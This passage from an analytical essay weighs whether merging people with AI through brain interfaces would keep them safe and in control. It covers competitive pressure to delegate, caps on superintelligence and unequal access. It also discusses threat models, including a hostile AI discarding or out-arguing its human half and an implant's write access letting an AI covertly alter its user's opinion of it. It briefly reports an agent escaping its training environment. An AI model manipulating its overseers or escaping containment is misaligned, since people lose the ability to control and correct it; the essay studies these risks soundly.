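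Gradual change therefore answers Schneider only if psychological continuity is what makes someone the same person. If survival depends on the living brain, replacing it slowly would be as fatal as replacing it quickly. Parfit himself thought identity was not what mattered, and that having a successor with the right connections to oneself could be nearly as good as surviving. This might comfort someone about to merge, but it fits poorly with Sutskever's wish for existing people to remain participants.

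Even a person who survived might not have gained any understanding. Suppose an AI in a data centre works out why the bridge will fail, and the device gives its owner a strong sense of having seen the reason, which the owner might not be able to tell from real insight. An engineer could also say whether thicker cables would help, while the owner would have to wait for the AI to answer. Jiang makes a related point about software that reads words from the brain. The user may only have been considering a word it detects, so the word should count as the user's own only once they have recognized and confirmed it. An idea from an AI should meet at least as high a standard. The person who receives it should be able to question it, apply it to a new case and reject it for reasons of their own.

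One test is to switch the device off and see what the person still understands. Bashkansky expects writing to the brain to make her think faster even with her AI off, which would be good evidence that something had become hers. But losing the understanding wouldn't prove that it had never been the person's own, since people can also lose knowledge when part of the brain stops working. The understanding could belong to the person and the AI together if the person's brain had been using the AI's reasoning to think about the bridge, but not if it had contributed only a feeling of agreement, because the person would then still just be approving the AI's reports.

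## Would merger keep people safe and in charge?

Musk hoped that merging with AI would stop it from turning on people. Sutskever assumed that the AI was already friendly and hoped that merging would keep people involved. Some objections defeat Musk's plan but barely apply to Sutskever's, while others apply to both.

### If the AI is hostile

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), the pseudonymous blogger niplav found no satisfactory explanation of how merging with AI would make it safe. The best candidate, Tim Urban's long post about Neuralink, left niplav unsure how the merging was supposed to work, so niplav listed some possibilities. A person might rate the outcomes an AI proposed, and the AI would pursue the ones they liked most. They might make the long-term plans and leave the short-term ones to the AI, or they might be able to overrule the AI at will. In most proposals,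 niplav concluded, the person still deals with a separate AI, only faster, and could do the same things with a keyboard.

Speed alone wouldn't protect anyone for long. If an implant lets people check an AI's work twice as fast, they lose the advantage once the AI becomes twice as fast. To keep it, they would have to improve the interface as quickly as other people improved the AI, which is unlikely because the brain itself is slow. But niplav allows that someone with a brain interface might follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and notice when it turns to something undesirable. That would be useful for as long as people could understand the reasoning.

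A hostile AI would also have a reason to get rid of its human half. niplav assumes an AI that pursues some goal as far as it can, and such an AI would achieve more of its goal without a person who can interfere. Merger would therefore help only if the AI were already aligned or pursued its goals less single-mindedly. Today's systems may not be that single-minded, which weakens the argument, but they do sometimes get around the limits people set for them. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from its closed training environment.

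niplav thinks Musk's picture of the AI as a third layer of the brain misleading, because the limbic system is not a cleverer planner than the cortex with different goals. An AI layer could be exactly that. Richard Price argued in 2017 that the control problem returns inside the merged person. Someone whose AI layer wanted something else, and could out-argue the rest of them, would be no safer than someone facing a separate AI, and would find it harder to get away.

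Write access makes this worse. People have long experience with verbal manipulation and are fairly good at resisting it, but niplav points out that nothing has prepared the brain to resist interference with its neurons. A device that could change someone's beliefs could also change their opinion of the AI, and they might keep approving its decisions without noticing the change. A read-only device avoids most of this danger, though the AI would still learn a lot about its user.

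Most of these objections don't apply to Sutskever's proposal, which starts from an AI that cares about people. Such an AI has no separate goal for people to obstruct, and niplav says that using an interface to align an AI that is already aligned is trivial. The objection to write access still applies, because the proposal requires such access. Even if every AI were friendly, a manufacturer, a government or a criminal could misuse a device that changes people's minds.

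### What brain interfaces could do for safety

Some of the better arguments for brain interfaces don't involve merger. Robert Long (2021), in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, distinguishes three uses for them, following an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg. Enhancement would make people more intelligent. Merger would join people with AI in some more radical sense, which Long, like niplav, finds unclear. He says merger seems quite unpopular among AI safety researchers as a way to align AI. The third use is to record people's brain activity and train AI on the recordings, so that it learns more about how people think and what they value.

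Suppose someone is judging an AI's answers. They can type yes or no, but their brain may also register that an answer was funny, faintly disgusting, or right for the wrong reason. An AI trained on those reactions might get a better idea of what people want. This would only require reading brain signals, perhaps without surgery. Long is cautious about how well it would work. Someone would have to work out which signals match which reactions, and asking people to rate answers on a finer scale might work just as well.

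Enhancement could help indirectly by making alignment researchers smarter. niplav objects that the people racing to build more powerful AI would buy the same implants, so the implants wouldn't help safety research catch up unless they also made people wiser.

*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that enhanced human minds, including people with brain implants and computer emulations of brains, would avoid the alignment problem entirely if they came before AI reached human level. A commenter replied that good brain extensions probably wouldn't come in time. The commenter seems right, since implants are still mostly used to move cursors, and Sutskever's version doesn't meet the post's timing condition anyway.

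Strad, another writer on the forum, suggests that an AI that was part of us would have its aims tied to ours more strongly than if we had only programmed them in. Strad calls this an intuition and asks whether being connected to a superintelligence would give anyone control of it. It might not, since a person's own desires conflict, and belonging to the same brain doesn't settle which one the person acts on. But Strad's idea suits Sutskever's friendly AI better than a hostile one, because merging might help a friendly AI keep understanding what people want as they change.

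### Why keep the human half?

A friendly AI might keep people safe but leave them with nothing to do. In 2017, shortly after Musk proposed merging as a way to stay relevant, the roboticist Michael Milford replied in The Conversation. He wrote that people might be useful in a combined system at first, doing whatever the machine did badly, but that the system would have less reason to include them as the machine improved. He considered having people check that the machine's decisions were ethical, but wondered how they could do this if the machine drew its conclusions from more data than any brain could comprehend.

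niplav describes the same change as a moving bottleneck. While the AI is worse than the person at most of a job, the AI holds the pair back. Once it is better, the person does. They think more slowly, and somebody or something has to translate the AI's increasingly strange ideas into human concepts. Trent McConaghy, in an essay he explains in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, presents brain interfaces as a practical way to compete with superintelligence. The bottleneck is a serious problem for that plan, because the competition would include the same AI without a human attached.

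An invented example shows how a person and an AI working together could fall further behind an AI working alone. Suppose a negotiation has ten steps, the AI needs a tenth of a second for each, and the person needs two more seconds to understand each one. The AI alone finishes in one second and the pair in 21. If the AI becomes twice as fast, it finishes in half a second, but the pair still needs 20.5. The AI alone goes from 21 times as fast as the pair to 41 times as fast, even though the pair also gets slightly faster.

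The person could save most of that time by following only the steps that matter, as a chief executive follows a few important deals. But if the AI chose which steps those were, the person would again have to trust its reports.

Competition could remove people from control even if everyone would prefer to keep them there. For example, two rival firms might each choose between keeping merged people in charge and delegating everything to AI. The table shows one firm's payoff, using invented numbers.

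| The firm's choice | Rival keeps merged people | Rival delegates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep merged people | 3 | 1 |
| Delegate | 4 | 2 |
| Delegate and pay a penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without the penalty, delegating is better whatever the rival does. A firm that delegates gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival keeps its people, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival delegates. So both firms delegate and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had kept their people. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise without a hostile AI or a wicked owner, so it applies to Sutskever's proposal as much as to Musk's.

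A penalty of 2 reverses the choice. A firm that delegates then earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by keeping its people, or 0 when it could have earned 1, so both firms keep their people. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect if firms were sure to pay it. If inspectors caught only 40% of the firms that delegated, a penalty of 2 would cost a firm 0.8 on average, which is less than the 1 it gains by delegating, so firms would delegate again. Catching them might be hard, because an inspector would have to distinguish a person who was following the AI's reasoning from one whose device only gave them a feeling of agreement.

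The penalty might also have to rise over time. If better AI increased the payoff for delegating alone from 4 to 6, a firm that paid the penalty of 2 would still get 4, more than the 3 it would get by keeping its people.

Firms that compete for years might restrain each other without any penalty. Each could threaten to delegate for good as soon as the other did. A firm that delegated would then gain 1 in the first year and lose 1 in every later year, so it would have reason to hold back if it expected the competition to last. This could work for two firms that can watch each other closely, but much less well among hundreds, and not at all if the first firm to delegate could drive the others out of business.

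If AIs are friendly, as Sutskever assumes, they might refuse to run firms without people. This further restraint could be enough if all of them refused. But people would then depend on the AIs' continued goodwill to keep their place, even though the merger was meant to give people a role of their own.

### Buterin's case for merging

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, came to merger in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* after finding fault with two other ways of handling superintelligence. The first was to let a single organisation build it, but he doubted that people would trust anyone with so much power. In nine small social media polls he ran, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting one group monopolise it. The second was to have many AIs compete so that none became dominant. He expected that balance to be unstable, because even Ethereum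 had needed deliberate effort to keep one piece of software from becoming too dominant. He also thought that people would end up as the AIs' pets even if the balance held.

He proposed bringing people and AI closer together, beginning with tools such as image editors in which an artist and an AI take turns revising a picture. Brain interfaces would later cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and people might eventually upload their minds to computers. He admitted that the later stages get weird, may be irreversible and could give powerful people further advantages.

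Buterin argues that if people give feedback at every step, they have less reason to leave the high-level planning to the AI, and the AI is less likely to do something completely contrary to human values. This improves on Musk's argument because it explains how the person would keep the AI on course. But giving feedback at every step also makes the pair slow. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours in 2024 about the essay, suspected that merging with AI was a "vain hope".

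One of Buterin's premises is that somebody will eventually build superintelligence unless a world government can stop every small group working on its own computers. But if nobody can stop those groups from building it, nobody can make them attach a human to it either. They could delegate while everyone else kept merged people, and would get the 4 in the table.

According to Coinlive, his follow-up essay *d/acc: one year later* proposes making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally responsible for it, and creating a worldwide "soft pause" that works through industrial hardware. Legal responsibility could act like the penalty in the table if it weighed more heavily on firms that left people out.

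In 2026 Buterin still wanted people to stay closely involved in what AI does. *ForkLog's Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reports that in February, after a developer described building an AI agent, he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs. A month later, *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (Buterin, 2026) argued that AI should be a bicycle for the mind. Both remarks fit his earlier case for merging, though people could act on them without an implant.

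### Limits on AI

Sutskever favoured a cap on superintelligence, though he didn't know how to impose one, and it might supply the missing restraint. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman made a similar proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with proof of safeguards before each new threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their reason for limiting even a perfectly aligned AI: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Sutskever started from much the same worry, but his merger proposal aims to raise people's understanding rather than limit the AI.

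OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and would set the first threshold according to whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a limit that moves can still constrain companies. But OpenAI hasn't specified the size of the penalty or the chance of getting caught, which determined the outcome of the game above.

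OpenAI recognises the competitive problem. It wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and says its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic is also holding back on its own for now. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a "speed limit" on AI and delayed training the company's next model by at least six weeks. These examples show that companies will sometimes accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety, but they give little evidence of whether a company would do so for decades.

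A cap would restrain delegation only indirectly. It would still let firms hand everything to AI, but they would gain less by doing so, because AI alone would have a smaller lead over a merged person. For this to work, the cap would have to be fairly low. But if it were so low that unaided people could follow what AI was doing, they would have much less need to merge. Merger would be most useful if AI were too advanced for ordinary people to understand but not so advanced that merged people badly slowed it down. Nobody knows how wide that range is, or whether it exists.

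Merger might also raise the cap, which Altman says can increase as human capabilities grow. If merged people counted towards human capabilities, regulators could permit more powerful AI each time the implants improved. Merged people might keep up, but everyone else would fall further behind AI that still counted as within human limits.

Sutskever doubts that a universal high income would last because political arrangements eventually change. If he is right, a cap on AI, a tax on delegation or a law requiring merged people to run companies wouldn't last either. Once the restraint ended, firms would again do better by delegating to AI. The device used for merging would also need lasting institutions, because somebody would have to maintain it and each new generation would have to accept it.

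Merged people might be able to defend their arrangement better than people living on a universal income. They would understand what was happening and might notice early that the rules were weakening, which could make merger last longer. But they would still need some way to resist, and a government or company that no longer needed their human half would have little reason to listen.

### Who could merge, and who would run the device

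Some people would refuse to merge because of their religion, the risk of surgery or a dislike of the idea, which Sutskever shares. They would go on reading their AI's reports, while merged people would understand the matters those reports described. A government could protect unmerged people by, for example, reserving some public offices for them or keeping its laws simple enough for them to follow. Merged people might come to resent both measures for holding them back. And if people who refused lost their say in public life, many would merge without wanting to.

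Others wouldn't have the choice. Émile Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, asks who will own the computers that digital minds run on and who will be allowed to merge. Torres argues that the technology billionaires will never let the masses join them, since they already live in gated communities and build bunkers. Those habits show that they like to live apart, but companies also make money by selling to as many people as possible, which is how mobile phones reached the poor. A more likely danger is that nearly everyone could buy some kind of merger, but only the rich could afford one good enough to let them follow what the most powerful AIs were doing.

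Torres is criticising Altman, who told The New Yorker in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud. Uploaded minds would have no bodies and could share memories so freely that individuals might blur together, so Torres concludes that they would be a new species. That objection is weaker against Neuralink++, which would leave people with their bodies and brains, but the question about ownership still applies fully.

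Unequal access would especially damage Musk's plan, which relied on merger being open to anyone who wanted it. People could say that "we are the AI collectively", as he put it in a 2016 interview that Long quotes, only if access were that open. If only a few thousand people could merge, everyone else would have to worry about what those few thousand wanted.

Even a cheap device would give its maker a great deal of power. The company would decide what the device could record and change, and might alter both with a software update years after the operation. Buterin therefore wanted a security-minded open-source movement to lead the development of brain interfaces, instead of venture-backed companies with secret designs. So far, however, the field has moved toward private companies such as Neuralink and Merge Labs.

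Open designs would let outsiders check what an implant does, but the AI half of a merged person would probably still have to run in someone else's data centre. The data centre's owner could raise the price or cut off the service. Someone who loses an AI assistant can look for another, but a merged person who was cut off would lose part of what they understood, perhaps including what they needed to know to argue with the owner.
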